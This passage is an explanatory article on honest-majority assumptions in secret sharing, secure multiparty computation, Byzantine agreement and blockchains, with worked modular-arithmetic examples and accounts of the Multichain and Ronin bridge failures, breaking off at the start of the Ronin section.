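# Honest-majority assumptions in secure computation and blockchains, and how they failed

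## What an honest-majority assumption says

An honest-majority assumption is the condition that most of a system's participants, or those who control most of the money or computing power behind it, follow its rules. Designers rely on it when they build something that no single person or company should control, such as a shared key or a cryptocurrency. Someone who asks several advisors and goes with the majority also relies on a version of it.

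A company might sign its checks with a secret digital key, giving five executives each a share of the key so that any three shares together can sign. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to make such shares. Each share is a point on a parabola, and the key is the height of the parabola at zero. Three points determine the parabola, while two leave every value of the key equally likely (Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, which makes this exact). Two executives who combine their shares therefore learn nothing about the key, and a dishonest one needs two accomplices to forge a signature.

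The key is safe only if no more than two executives misuse their shares or let a thief copy them. It remains usable only if at least three still have their shares and are willing to use them. Both conditions can hold even when four of the five shares have been lost or copied. If a fire destroys two shares and a thief copies two of the remaining three, the company can still reconstruct the key and the thief cannot.

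Each executive is a *party*, or participant in a protocol (a fixed set of rules for exchanging messages). Each party is counted separately, regardless of who controls it. A *corrupted party* is one that an adversary controls. The *threshold* is the largest number of corrupted parties for which a guarantee still holds, usually written as *t* out of *n* parties. Under an honest-majority assumption, fewer than half of the *n* parties are corrupted, so at most two of the five executives can be.

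### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have a word for each of the two conditions on the key. *Safety* means that the system accepts no wrong or contradictory result, such as a check that three executives never agreed to sign. *Liveness* means that the system keeps producing results. Safety alone is easy to get. According to a piece of folklore that *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* (2016) repeats, a designer only has to make the system do nothing. Having both is harder, because a change that helps one often costs the other. For five holders the trade looks like this:

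| Shares needed to sign | Stolen shares the key survives | Lost shares the key survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

With *n* holders and *k* shares needed, the key survives *k* − 1 thefts and *n* − *k* losses. These add up to *n* − 1, so for a given *n*, the company can only increase protection against one by reducing protection against the other. Requiring three out of five shares balances them, since the key then survives two thefts and two losses.

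Systems that vote on a common record have a similar trade-off with different thresholds. Neu, Sridhar and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum*, give a safety threshold and a liveness threshold for each size of quorum, the share of votes that a decision needs. With a quorum of two thirds, both thresholds are one third. If the quorum is raised to four fifths, corrupted voters who hold more than one fifth of the votes can block every decision by staying silent. But two contradictory decisions would each need four fifths of the votes, and any two groups of that size share at least three fifths of the voters, all of whom would have to vote both ways. Safety therefore holds until about 60% of the voters are corrupted. Some users would accept that trade-off. Neu and colleagues mention people who make high-value payments, for whom an outage may do less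 harm than a payment that is later reversed. An outage is also easier to repair, for instance by removing the offending voters.

How much harm a faulty party can do depends on the kind of fault. A party that has crashed just stops. A *semi-honest* party follows every rule but passes what it sees to the adversary, which can reveal secrets but does no harm to a public ledger. A *malicious* party, also called Byzantine, may do anything, including sending different messages to different people. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) also considers parties that will break safety if they can but otherwise keep the system running, perhaps because they earn fees from it. A protocol can tolerate more corrupted parties in total if some are of this type than if all of them would do any damage they could.

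Proofs normally also assume the worst case of *collusion*, or secret cooperation between parties who should act separately, by treating all corrupted parties as controlled by one adversary. For example, two thieves who each hold two shares cannot sign a check alone, but they can if they combine their shares.

### What the system counts

In secure multiparty computation, several parties compute a result from their private data without showing the data to one another. A group of employers might work out the average pay in their city this way. The employers know one another's identities and each counts once, so a majority means more than half of the names on a known list.

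Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) point out in *Permissionless Consensus* that an open system has no list of possible participants, that participants can come and go at any time, and that one participant can use any number of names. Under those conditions, a rule such as "wait for votes from more than two thirds of the participants" is not well defined.

In a *Sybil attack*, one actor poses as many participants. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) distinguished entities, the real actors, from identities, the names under which they appear. Many systems at the time stored copies of data at several remote sites so that one bad site could do no harm. The copies gave no protection if a single actor controlled all of those sites.

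Without an authority that vouches for identities, two strangers can directly prove that they are distinct only by performing a task that one of them could not perform alone, such as solving two computational puzzles within the same short time. Douceur proved that an actor with ten times the resources of the weakest participant can still pass as ten participants. If the tests happen at different times, one machine can pass them in turn and collect unlimited identities. Established participants could vouch for newcomers, but a large enough group of corrupted participants can vouch for any number of fakes. The tests would be reliable only if, among other things, everyone had nearly equal resources and everyone tested everyone else at once, conditions that Douceur considered unrealistic for a large system.

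Open systems get around the problem by counting something costly. *Decentralized Consensus from Quantum Proof of Position* (2026) still describes this as the typical remedy, with a participant's power roughly proportional to its share of some economic resource. Bitcoin, the first open system to work this way, counts computing power. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008) rejected one vote per internet address, since anyone who could obtain many addresses would subvert the rule, and proposed what is essentially one vote per processor. Nakamoto's puzzle closely resembles one that Douceur had described, but it serves another purpose. By design, an actor with ten times the computing power gets ten times the weight, whether it appears under one name or a thousand. However, the count no longer shows how many actors there are, since the majority of the computing power may belong to one person or to ten thousand.

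### Blocks, miners and forks

A *blockchain* is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in matching copies. New transactions enter it in batches called *blocks*. Each block contains a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the previous block, and the hash changes if anyone alters that block. Anyone who wants to change an old payment must therefore rebuild its block and all the blocks after it.

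In Bitcoin this rebuilding takes a lot of computation. A *miner* gathers new payments into a block and tries one number after another until the block's hash begins with a required number of zeros. This scheme is called *proof of work*: finding a number that works takes a great many attempts, but anyone can check it with a single calculation. A miner's chance of producing the next block equals its share of the *hash power*, the total computing power miners spend on the search. The successful miner earns new coins and transaction fees.

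Sometimes two miners find a block at almost the same moment, and the chain splits into two branches, which is called a *fork*. Miners work on whichever branch reached them first, and when one branch grows longer they all switch to it. The blocks on the shorter branch drop out of the ledger, which is called a *reorganization*. Small reorganizations happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause one deliberately to *double-spend* coins. The attacker pays a merchant, secretly builds a branch in which the same coins go back to the attacker, and publishes it once the merchant has delivered and the secret branch is longer. An attacker with more than half of the hash power can always complete a double-spend eventually, and can also keep chosen payments out of the ledger, which is a failure of liveness for the people who sent them. The attacker still cannot take a stranger's coins or create coins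 from nothing, because honest computers reject blocks that contain invalid payments.

Nakamoto's condition for security is that honest nodes together control more computing power than "any cooperating group of attacker nodes". Under this condition, honest nodes with 40% of the hash power are enough against two rival groups with 30% each, provided that the rivals never combine. The usual honest-majority assumption is stricter and applies whether or not the attackers cooperate.

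*Proof of stake* replaces computing power with deposits. On Ethereum, another large blockchain, a user who locks up 32 ether, its currency, as a *stake* can run a *validator*, which votes on blocks. One owner can run many validators, so voting power again depends on money. Once validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for a block in the required way, it reaches *finality*, meaning nobody can reverse it unless validators with a stated share of the stake break the rules. Safety and liveness again have separate thresholds. According to *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a page of the project's documentation, validators with more than a third of the stake can prevent finality by not voting, while an attacker with two thirds can also replace finalized blocks.

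### Four claims in one phrase

A security proof shows that a system keeps its guarantees if the corrupted parties stay within the threshold. Whether they will is an empirical question that the proof leaves open. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) distinguish two questions: how large a share of the costly resource an attacker can control before security fails, and how unlikely it is that an attacker controls more than this and uses it. Researchers have answered the first for a range of systems. Budish and colleagues argue that the second makes no sense without an economic model of what an attack costs.

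The likelihood of failure matters even when the only danger is broken machinery. In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) describe the choice of assumption as a belief about the world, and calculate the reliability of a system of three machines that needs two of them working. If each machine fails with a probability of 1%, the chance that two or three fail is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, so the system is reliable 99.97% of the time. This calculation assumes that machines fail independently, a simplification that Frank and colleagues say is unrealistic. If one cause always brought down all three together, the system would be reliable 99% of the time, the same as a single machine.

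"Most of the parties are honest" is shorthand for four claims: the parties are separate, they are not corrupted, they have reason to stay honest, and they are right. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

An example in Shamir's paper shows that the mathematics depends only on the number of shares, not on whether separate people hold them. A company can give its president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. Any three shares are still enough to sign a check, but the president can now sign alone. The company does this openly and on purpose, but the same mathematics applies if an assistant secretly has access to three executives' shares, and an outsider who counts the shares will see no difference.

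One adversary can corrupt parties that have different owners. Frank and colleagues mention Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service for tamper-resistant records, and the key recovery service of the messaging app Signal. Both use special processor hardware to protect against a break-in on any one machine, but researchers regularly find flaws in such hardware. A single flaw can expose every machine that shares the design, no matter how many organizations run them. The assumption that most parties are uncorrupted also applies to a particular moment, so an inspection last year is only weak evidence for it today.

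Incentives are supposed to keep the honest-majority assumption true over time. Nakamoto argued that an attacker with most of the computing power would earn more by mining honestly than by stealing back payments, which would undermine the value of the attacker's own coins. This argument works only if an attack lowers the coin's price, and Budish and colleagues call the empirical evidence for that weak. Proof of stake is meant to deter attacks more directly, because the protocol holds validators' deposits and can destroy them.

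The last claim, that the parties are right, is the easiest to overlook because the theory defines an honest party as one that follows the protocol. Google and Facebook have found processors that silently compute wrong results. These errors are unintended and rare, about 0.01% at Google compared with a yearly failure rate of 4% for ordinary server faults. According to Ethereum's documentation, a bug in a program that most validators run could make an incorrect chain final. A theorist can classify the affected validators as faulty, so the theorem still holds, but a user who had considered only the validators' motives would not have foreseen the problem.

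The gap between being honest and being right is even wider on questions of fact, where the majority can be wrong even if all the members are separate, uncorrupted and sincere. A blockchain has to settle which of two conflicting payments came first, and for Nakamoto's purposes that is the one the majority accepted as first, so the vote largely determines the answer. But a jury's vote can't change whether the defendant was at the scene, and a vote by a panel of AI systems can't change whether two drugs are safe together.

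## Secure computation: where the limits of one third and one half come from

Employers who want to know the average pay in their city could each send a figure to an accountant they all trust, who would announce the average and keep everything else secret. Secure multiparty computation replaces the accountant with messages that the employers exchange among themselves. Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues (2006), in *On Combining Privacy with Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*, call a protocol secure if an adversary can do no more harm in it than it could if the parties had such a trusted helper.

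Five guarantees follow from this definition:

- *Privacy*: no party learns more than its own result and what follows from it.
- *Correctness*: the results are right for the inputs that the parties supplied.
- *Independence of inputs*: nobody the adversary controls can base an input on what an honest party has entered. Otherwise a bidder in a sealed auction might manage to bid a dollar more than a rival without ever learning the rival's bid.
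- *Fairness*: if one party receives its result, all of them do.
- *Guaranteed output delivery*: the honest parties receive their results whatever the corrupted parties do.

Cohen and Lindell (2014), in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*, show that a protocol can be fair without guaranteeing output. They start with a protocol that always delivers output and add an opening round in which every party must announce that it is ready. If any party stays silent, everyone stops. A single party can therefore cancel the computation, but only before anyone has learned anything, so the protocol is still fair.

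No protocol can prevent the problems that the accountant could not prevent. For example, an employer can report a false payroll, and if only two employers take part, each can work out the other's figure from the average.

### Adding and multiplying secrets

Shamir's scheme, which protected the company's signing key, can also be used for computation. Suppose three parties, at most one of them corrupted, do all arithmetic modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. A straight line is enough to hide a secret because at most one party is corrupted.

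A party with the secret input 7 picks a random slope, say 3, and gives parties 1, 2 and 3 the values of the line f(x) = 7 + 3x at their own numbers, modulo 11. The values are 10, 13 and 16, so the shares are 10, 2 and 5. Another party shares the input 4 using the line g(x) = 4 + 2x, which gives the shares 6, 8 and 10.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the input 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
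| Shares of the input 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Each party adds its two shares | 5 | 10 | 4 | 0 (11 modulo 11) |
| Each party multiplies its two shares | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 (28 modulo 11) |

Party 1 learns nothing about the secret from its share of 10. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, or any of the other nine values with a matching slope, all equally likely. Any two parties can work out the whole line. Parties 1 and 2 see the height change from 10 to 2, which is a step of 3 modulo 11, and going back one step from 10 gives the secret, 7. Parties 2 and 3 find the same slope and get 7 by going back two steps from 2. Parties 1 and 3 see a change of 6 over two steps, so they also find a slope of 3 and a secret of 7.

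To add the inputs, each party adds the two shares it holds. The sums 5, 10 and 4 lie on a line whose height at zero is 7 + 4 = 11, or 0 modulo 11. In practice, the parties choose a prime larger than any possible total, so the remainder is the total itself. The parties don't need to exchange messages after adding their shares until they want to reveal the answer. If computations involved only addition, privacy would not require an honest majority. The three parties could share their inputs along parabolas, and two spies who pooled their shares would still learn only the total and what they could deduce from it.

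Multiplication is the step that requires a majority. The product of two lines is a parabola, here 28 + 26x + 6x², and the parties need three points to find its height at zero. Modulo 11, their products at points 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 5 and 6. The height at zero is three times the first product, minus three times the second, plus the third. This gives 15 − 15 + 6 = 6, which is the remainder when 28 is divided by 11. Two parties who drew a straight line through the first two products would get 5 instead of 6.

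A scheme that hides secrets from *t* corrupted parties uses curves of degree *t*. Multiplying two such curves gives a curve of degree 2*t*, and the parties need 2*t* + 1 points to recover its height at zero, so *t* must be less than half of the number of parties, *n*.

The parties usually want to continue computing with the product, so they must put it back on a line without revealing it. Each party shares its own product along a new random line. If the slopes are 1, 4 and 2, party 1 hands out 6, 7 and 8, party 2 hands out 9, 2 and 6, and party 3 hands out 8, 10 and 1. Every party then combines the three numbers it received, using the same weights as before (3, −3 and 1). The results are 10, 3 and 7, which lie on the line 6 + 4x. The parties now hold ordinary shares of 6 and can add or multiply again.

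Additions and multiplications are enough to build any computation. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988), in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, proved that if all *n* parties follow the rules, they can compute every function without any group of fewer than half of them learning anything extra. They also proved that one half is the best possible limit. If parties may break the rules, the limit falls to one third.

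### One liar among three

Suppose that the secret is 7 and party 3 reports its share as 6 instead of 5. The points 10, 2 and 6 do not lie on a line, so parties 1 and 2 can tell that something is wrong. Party 1 trusts its own share, but it cannot tell which of the other two has lied. Its share gives a secret of 7 when combined with party 2's share and 1 when combined with party 3's.

With a fourth party, whose share is 8, the parties can correct one false share. The three honest points, 10, 2 and 8, are on one line, while any line through the false point passes through at most one honest point. Similarly, 3*t* + 1 parties can correct *t* false shares, because the true curve passes through at least 2*t* + 1 of the reported points, while a false curve can pass through at most *t* false points and *t* honest ones, or 2*t* in total.

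The number 3*t* + 1 also comes up in the more basic problem of agreeing on what somebody said. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

Suppose a loyal commander orders two lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because he has to obey a loyal commander. Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor. He tells the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second truthfully reports his order to the first. The first lieutenant has received the same messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same argument, the second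 lieutenant must obey his own order and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants now do opposite things, and no other exchange of messages would help, because a traitor can always keep his story consistent.

Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such problems often go wrong, but this conclusion also has a rigorous proof. They then extend it to larger armies. If six generals had a method that survived two traitors, three generals could use it by each playing two of the six roles. One traitor among the three would play only two roles, so the three could survive one traitor, which is impossible. In general, *m* traitors require at least 3*m* + 1 generals. Settling for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, does not lower the number.

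With four generals, one of them a traitor, the loyal generals can reach agreement by a simple method. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and follows the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report truthfully, so they have the same three versions and reach the same decision.

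An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), showed that three processors cannot cope if one of them is faulty. Engineers had generally assumed that they could. A vote among three machines works only if the working machines start from the same input. A broken sensor can give them different inputs even through a single shared wire, because a weak signal may register as a 0 on one machine and a 1 on another.

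### From one third to one half

The commander could split his lieutenants because he spoke to each one alone. A *broadcast channel* prevents this by delivering the same messages to all parties, and digital signatures have a similar effect. If the commander has to sign his orders, the lieutenants can show each other what they received, and two different orders with his signature prove that he is the traitor. With signatures, Lamport and colleagues solve the generals' problem for any number of traitors, but the generals must be able to recognize each other's signatures in advance.

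With broadcast alone, party 1 cannot tell whether party 2 or party 3 misreported a share. So the sharer gives party 3 a tag, 5*k* + *c*, along with its share 5, and gives party 1 the random numbers *k* and *c* to check the tag. Party 3 must show the tag with its share. Since it knows neither *k* nor *c*, it can only guess a valid tag for a false share. The guess succeeds with probability 1 in 11 here, and almost never with a large prime. The sharer may also be corrupted and hand out bad shares or tags, so the parties use broadcast to settle complaints about it publicly.

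Several groups worked out these results within a few years. *Completeness Theorem for Protocols with Honest Majority* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) showed how to carry out any joint computation without leaks if a majority is honest, but its protocol is only safe against adversaries with limited computing power. *Information-theoretic security without an honest majority* (Broadbent and Tapp, 2007) credits the limit of one third against unlimited computing power to two 1988 papers, one by Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson and the other by Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård. It credits Rabin and Ben-Or (1989) with raising the limit to one half when broadcast is available. Beaver's *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* also reached one half without unproven cryptographic assumptions.

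*Secure Multi-Party Computation without Agreement* (Goldwasser and Lindell, 2005) summarizes what is possible against malicious parties. The table also covers corrupted parties that follow the protocol but try to learn private information.

| Corrupted parties | Most allowed out of ten | Guarantees | What the protocol needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half, semi-honest | 4 | All five | A private channel between each pair of parties |
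| Fewer than a third, malicious | 3 | All five | Private channels |
| Fewer than half, malicious | 4 | All five, with a tiny chance of error | Private channels, and broadcast or signature keys set up in advance |
| Any number short of all, malicious | 9 | Privacy, correctness and independence of inputs | Broadcast and unproven assumptions about hard mathematical problems |

### Why a fair coin needs an honest majority

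Even with broadcast and cryptography, the limit for all five guarantees cannot exceed one half. The proof concerns one of the simplest joint tasks, a coin toss between two people on the telephone. If one hangs up, the other has to name a result alone, because otherwise either person could block an unwelcome toss by hanging up. Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that one of the two can always exploit this to bias the result.

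Suppose the two, A and B, talk for *r* rounds, with A speaking first in each. At every point in the call, each has a default bit, which is the result they would announce if the other fell silent then. Before the first message, the defaults are independent, so they match about half the time. After the last message, the defaults are the final results, which should always match. Some of the messages must therefore make the defaults more likely to match.

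Suppose A is about to send such a message. If A hangs up now, B will announce its old default bit. If A sends the message and then hangs up, B will announce a new default bit, which is more likely to match A's. An attacker in A's position who wants the result to be 0 looks at A's default bit. If it is 0, the attacker sends the message and then hangs up. If it is 1, the attacker hangs up without sending it. An attacker who wants a 1 does the reverse.

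The biases of these two strategies add up to the increase in the chance of a match that the message causes. B has the same pair of strategies for each message that B sends. That makes four strategies per round, and their biases over the whole call add up to the chance of a match at the end minus the chance at the beginning. Cleve adds one more strategy, in which A never says anything, in case B's first default is biased. If the honest parties always agree, the 4*r* + 1 biases add up to at least one half, so at least one of the strategies has a bias of 1/(8*r* + 2) or more. With ten rounds, someone can make their preferred side come up at least 51.2% of the time.

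No encryption can prevent the attack, because the attacker only runs the honest program and decides when to stop. To extend the proof to many parties, Cleve divides them into two halves and treats each half as one of the two people on the telephone. Half of the parties, acting together, can therefore bias the coin. If more than half are honest, quitting early doesn't help the attackers, because the honest parties hold enough shares to finish without them.

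More rounds reduce the bias. Cleve described a two-party protocol whose bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√*r* over *r* rounds, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many rounds. *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (Beimel, Omri and Orlov, 2018) reports that Moran, Naor and Segev later found a two-party protocol that achieves 1/*r*, in line with Cleve's limit. The paper also constructs protocols for other tasks that are unfair only with a small probability, as long as the number of parties is fixed and fewer than two thirds of them are corrupted. But an adversary can again force a bias of roughly 1/√*r* when the number of parties is large relative to the number of rounds, according to *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2021).

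A few tasks can be computed fairly with any number of corrupted parties. Cohen and Lindell mention two: finding out whether at least one party has said yes, and taking the majority of three yes-or-no inputs.

### Protocols that any party can stop

If designers give up fairness and guaranteed delivery, they can keep the other guarantees against any number of corrupted parties. Under this weaker standard, called *security with abort*, the adversary may see its results and then stop the protocol before the honest parties get theirs, but it cannot learn anything more or make anyone accept a wrong result. Ishai and colleagues write that each party's privacy is then "entirely in its own hands", even if everyone else conspires against it.

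The drawback is that a single malicious party can stop the whole computation. Ishai and colleagues imagine an election that any voter can disrupt, and consider the guarantee essentially useless in a system with many parties. Cohen and Lindell give the example of poker played by exchanging messages, where a player could end the game after being dealt a bad hand. Goldwasser and Lindell's protocols don't need broadcast or keys set up in advance, but some honest parties may receive results while others abort.

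An honest majority can repair this with secret sharing. Cohen and colleagues describe a method in which the parties use a protocol with abort to compute shares of the result. Any set of fewer than half the shares reveals nothing about the result, so a corrupted minority that stops the protocol at this stage learns nothing. If the protocol finishes, the minority can no longer interfere, because the honest majority has enough shares to recover the result and can correct any false shares.

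For some tasks the designer can also remove the incentive to stop. Broadbent and Tapp built a veto protocol in which silence counts as a veto, so nobody can block the outcome by refusing to take part. Any participant can make their voting protocol abort, however, and participants may still learn what a completed vote would have told them.

Ishai and colleagues showed that, for tasks with several stages, no single protocol can both deliver results when most parties are honest and protect privacy when most are corrupted. *MPC vs. SFE* (Beerliová-Trubíniová, Fitzi and colleagues, 2008) describes such tasks as ongoing computations, in which the parties can receive results and supply new inputs along the way. One example is storing a secret now and opening it later.

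Suppose that *n* parties share a secret so that no *n* − 1 of them can recover it. If one party later withholds its share, the other *n* − 1 cannot recover the secret even if they are all honest, because they have the same information they would have had as conspirators. More generally, no protocol can both deliver results despite *s* malicious parties and keep secrets from *t* spies if *s* + *t* is *n* or more. The company with five key holders faced the same limit, since the number of thefts and the number of losses its key could survive always added up to four.

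For a one-off computation, Ishai and colleagues found a partial solution. The parties first run a protocol with abort that computes shares of the result. If someone stops it, the parties start again with an honest-majority protocol. This works if the malicious parties are a minority, or if any number of parties spy but follow the rules. A malicious majority can defeat it by stopping the first stage and then reading everyone's inputs during the second.

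In another version, the parties repeat the first stage after each failure and expel the party that caused it, instead of falling back on the weaker protocol. With *t* corrupted parties, they need at most *t* + 1 attempts. The adversary may see a result in each attempt and change its inputs before the next. In a yes-or-no vote it gains no information this way, because the first tally already showed how many honest parties voted yes. The protocol therefore preserves privacy against a malicious majority but not correctness, since the corrupted voters can adjust their votes until there is a tie. For computations in general, Ishai and colleagues proved that no protocol with a fixed number of rounds can combine full security against a malicious minority with privacy against a malicious majority. In 2006 they left open whether protocols with a growing number of rounds could do so.

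### What happens past the limit

Honest-majority protocols fail abruptly once too many parties are corrupted. In the three-party example, one corrupted party learns nothing about the secret 7, but an adversary that controls two parties can recover every secret the three have shared.

It can also forge results. Suppose parties 2 and 3 are corrupted and want the secret 7 to come out as 0. They know the line, so they know party 1 holds the share 10. The line that starts at 0 and passes through party 1's share has the heights 9 and 8 at their own positions. They report these numbers, and without tags party 1 would see three points on a line and accept 0 as the secret. Tags expose the forgery if the sharer is honest, because parties 2 and 3 do not know the numbers party 1 uses to check the tags. But if party 2 shared the secret itself, it chose those numbers and can make valid tags for the false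 shares. It can therefore read the other parties' inputs before changing its own.

If the honest parties wait for a result, the corrupted parties can refuse to give one. All five guarantees have then failed, and Ishai and colleagues describe such protocols as "completely compromised" without an honest majority. Privacy is lost even if the corrupted majority follows every rule.

A breach of privacy also leaves no trace in the protocol. Two employers can pool their shares in private and still send the third exactly the messages that honest employers would have sent. Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer (1999), in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, note that even at the end of a protocol the parties typically do not know which of them the adversary controlled. A double-spend on a blockchain, by contrast, replaces blocks that other people have already seen. Parties who kept their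 old shares can also pool them years after the computation ends. A long run without any known leak is therefore weak evidence that the majority is honest.

In exchange, the parties get secrecy that does not depend on unproven mathematics. A minority that holds too few shares cannot find the secret, however much computing power it has. Protocols that protect privacy against a corrupted majority rely on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, so an adversary who recorded the messages might be able to read them if someone later finds a faster way to solve those problems. The advantage of an honest majority is smaller in practice because the theorems assume perfectly private channels between the parties. Over the internet, the parties usually create these channels with encryption, most of which also relies on hard problems.

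### When counting parties misleads

A threshold treats all groups of the same size as equally likely to conspire. Hirt and Maurer replaced it with an *adversary structure*, a list of sets of parties from which the adversary may choose one set to control.

Fitzi and colleagues state when the parties can compute every function without relying on computationally hard problems. If corrupted parties only spy, no two of the listed sets of possibly corrupt parties may together cover everyone. If they are malicious, no three may, but if the parties have a broadcast channel and accept a tiny chance of error, it is again enough that no two do. The limits of one half and one third are special cases of these conditions. When two sets cover everyone, the parties face the same problem as the two people on the telephone, either of whom may be cheating, and when three sets do, they face the problem of the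 three generals.

Suppose four organizations each run one server. A court could compel organizations 1 and 2, which are in the same country, to hand over their data. Organizations 1 and 3 use the same software, so one flaw would expose both. Organization 4 has nothing in common with the others, but a thief might bribe its staff. The list of possible compromises therefore has three sets: {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {4}.

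If only the number of spies matters, four parties can tolerate one, since two would already be half. But a single court order can break a system designed with that threshold. A safe protocol still exists by Hirt and Maurer's condition, because no two sets on the list cover all four organizations. One way to get it is to leave out organization 1, which is involved in two of the three dangers. Of the remaining three organizations, the court order reaches only organization 2, the flaw only organization 3 and the bribe only organization 4. The three-party scheme with lines is safe against one spy, so the group is safer with three servers than with four. Organization 1 can still contribute an input by dividing it into shares for the other three.

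The list can also distinguish between spying and breaking the rules. With three parties, earlier protocols could tolerate at most one spy, which could be any of the three. Fitzi and colleagues found a protocol that is still safe if party 1 spies or if either of the other two is malicious, provided only one of these happens. This is useful to a designer who has good reason to expect that one particular party will do no worse than spy.

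Adversary structures have their own drawbacks. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of parties, and Fitzi and colleagues proved that for some lists every protocol takes an impractical amount of work. The list is also an assumption. If the court order and the software flaw come at the same time, the adversary controls organizations 1, 2 and 3, a set that is not on the list, and the remaining protection fails. Writing a good list requires knowing who owns each server, where it is and what software it runs, and the protocol's messages don't contain this information.

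## Key committees whose members were not separate

The company in Shamir's example could rebuild its signing key from any three of the five shares, but whoever rebuilt it would then have the whole key and could sign further checks alone. *Threshold signing* removes that risk. A set number of group members must still take part in each signature, but they compute it from their shares without ever assembling the key.

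A toy version can reuse the three-party example, in which the secret 7 gives parties 1 and 2 the shares 10 and 2, modulo 11. Suppose the secret is a signing key, and signing a message means multiplying the key by the message, here 3. Party 1 multiplies its share by 3 and gets 30, which is 8 modulo 11, while party 2 gets 6. The line through 8 at position 1 and 6 at position 2 has the value 10 at position 0. This equals 7 × 3 = 21 modulo 11, so the two parties have computed the signature without rebuilding the key. In this version, anyone could find the key by dividing the signature by the message. Real schemes mix in secret random numbers to prevent that, and some also need secure multiplication.

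In a plain *multi-signature* scheme, each member has a complete key, and a program on the blockchain pays out once it has counted enough valid signatures. This involves no secure computation, and the ledger records which keys signed. A threshold signature looks the same whichever members took part, so outsiders can't tell who they were or how many took part. With either method, the signatures don't show who controls the keys.

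Many such committees guard *bridges*, services that move coins between blockchains. One blockchain cannot directly verify what happened on another, so a bridge typically holds a customer's coins on the first and issues matching tokens on the second. When the customer returns the tokens, the committee confirms this and releases the coins. Anyone who controls enough of the committee can release all the coins the bridge holds.

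### Multichain: one cloud account

Multichain, a bridge that closed in July 2023, used threshold signing, with the key divided among several servers. According to its team, all the servers ran under the personal cloud account of the chief executive, known as Zhaojun.

Chinese police detained Zhaojun on May 21 and took his computers, phones, hardware wallets and recovery phrases, according to the team's statement, reported in DL News' *Crypto bridge Multichain says it’s ceasing operations after CEO and sister arrested*. The team then learned that someone had revoked its access to the nodes' servers. It could not finish an upgrade, and by late May users were complaining that coins sent across the bridge had not arrived. The team first cited force majeure and later said it had lost contact with Zhaojun. It eventually said it had not disclosed the arrest because of local laws, The Block reported.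 On June 4 the engineers fixed the fault with access information from Zhaojun's home computer. His family gave them limited access for that purpose only, according to Blockworks' *Multichain*.

DL News reports that $125 million was then moved out on July 6, while Blockworks reports more than $130 million on July 7. Zhaojun's sister told the team that she had found a login to the cloud platform from an IP address in Kunming, China. On July 9 she moved the remaining user funds, about $220 million, to wallets she controlled. The team said she did this to protect the funds. Police detained her on July 13, and the next day the team announced that it was shutting down. It had to ask the domain registrar to take down its website because it lacked the access to do so itself.

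Anyone can check the transfers on public ledgers, but the reports of the arrests, the cloud account and the Kunming login come from the team. The team knew of the login only through the sister, and it did not say whether the police or an intruder took the first $125 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, suspected an inside job. Blockworks attributed the withdrawals to Zhaojun and his sister, but the team's statement, as Blockworks reports it, does not support that.

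The admission about the cloud account is more credible than the rest because it embarrasses the team and fits the events, in which a single arrest cut the engineers off and a relative was able to move $220 million. Yajin Zhou, head of the security firm BlockSec, also told DL News that the chief executive alone managed all the keys.

If only one party really holds a key, a single theft or loss is enough to make the system fail. Multichain had trouble with liveness in May, when its key holder disappeared, and lost safety in July, when somebody else used his access. Mikko Ohtamaa, an independent security researcher, told DL News that an audit could easily have revealed the reliance on one account or one legal entity. He thinks bridge auditors should examine who controls the keys as well as the code.

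### Ronin: four keys and a forgotten permission

Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. Ronin's bridge used a multi-signature scheme in which nine validators each had a key and any five could approve a withdrawal. On March 23, 2022, an attacker forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth one dollar. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* put the total at $625 million.

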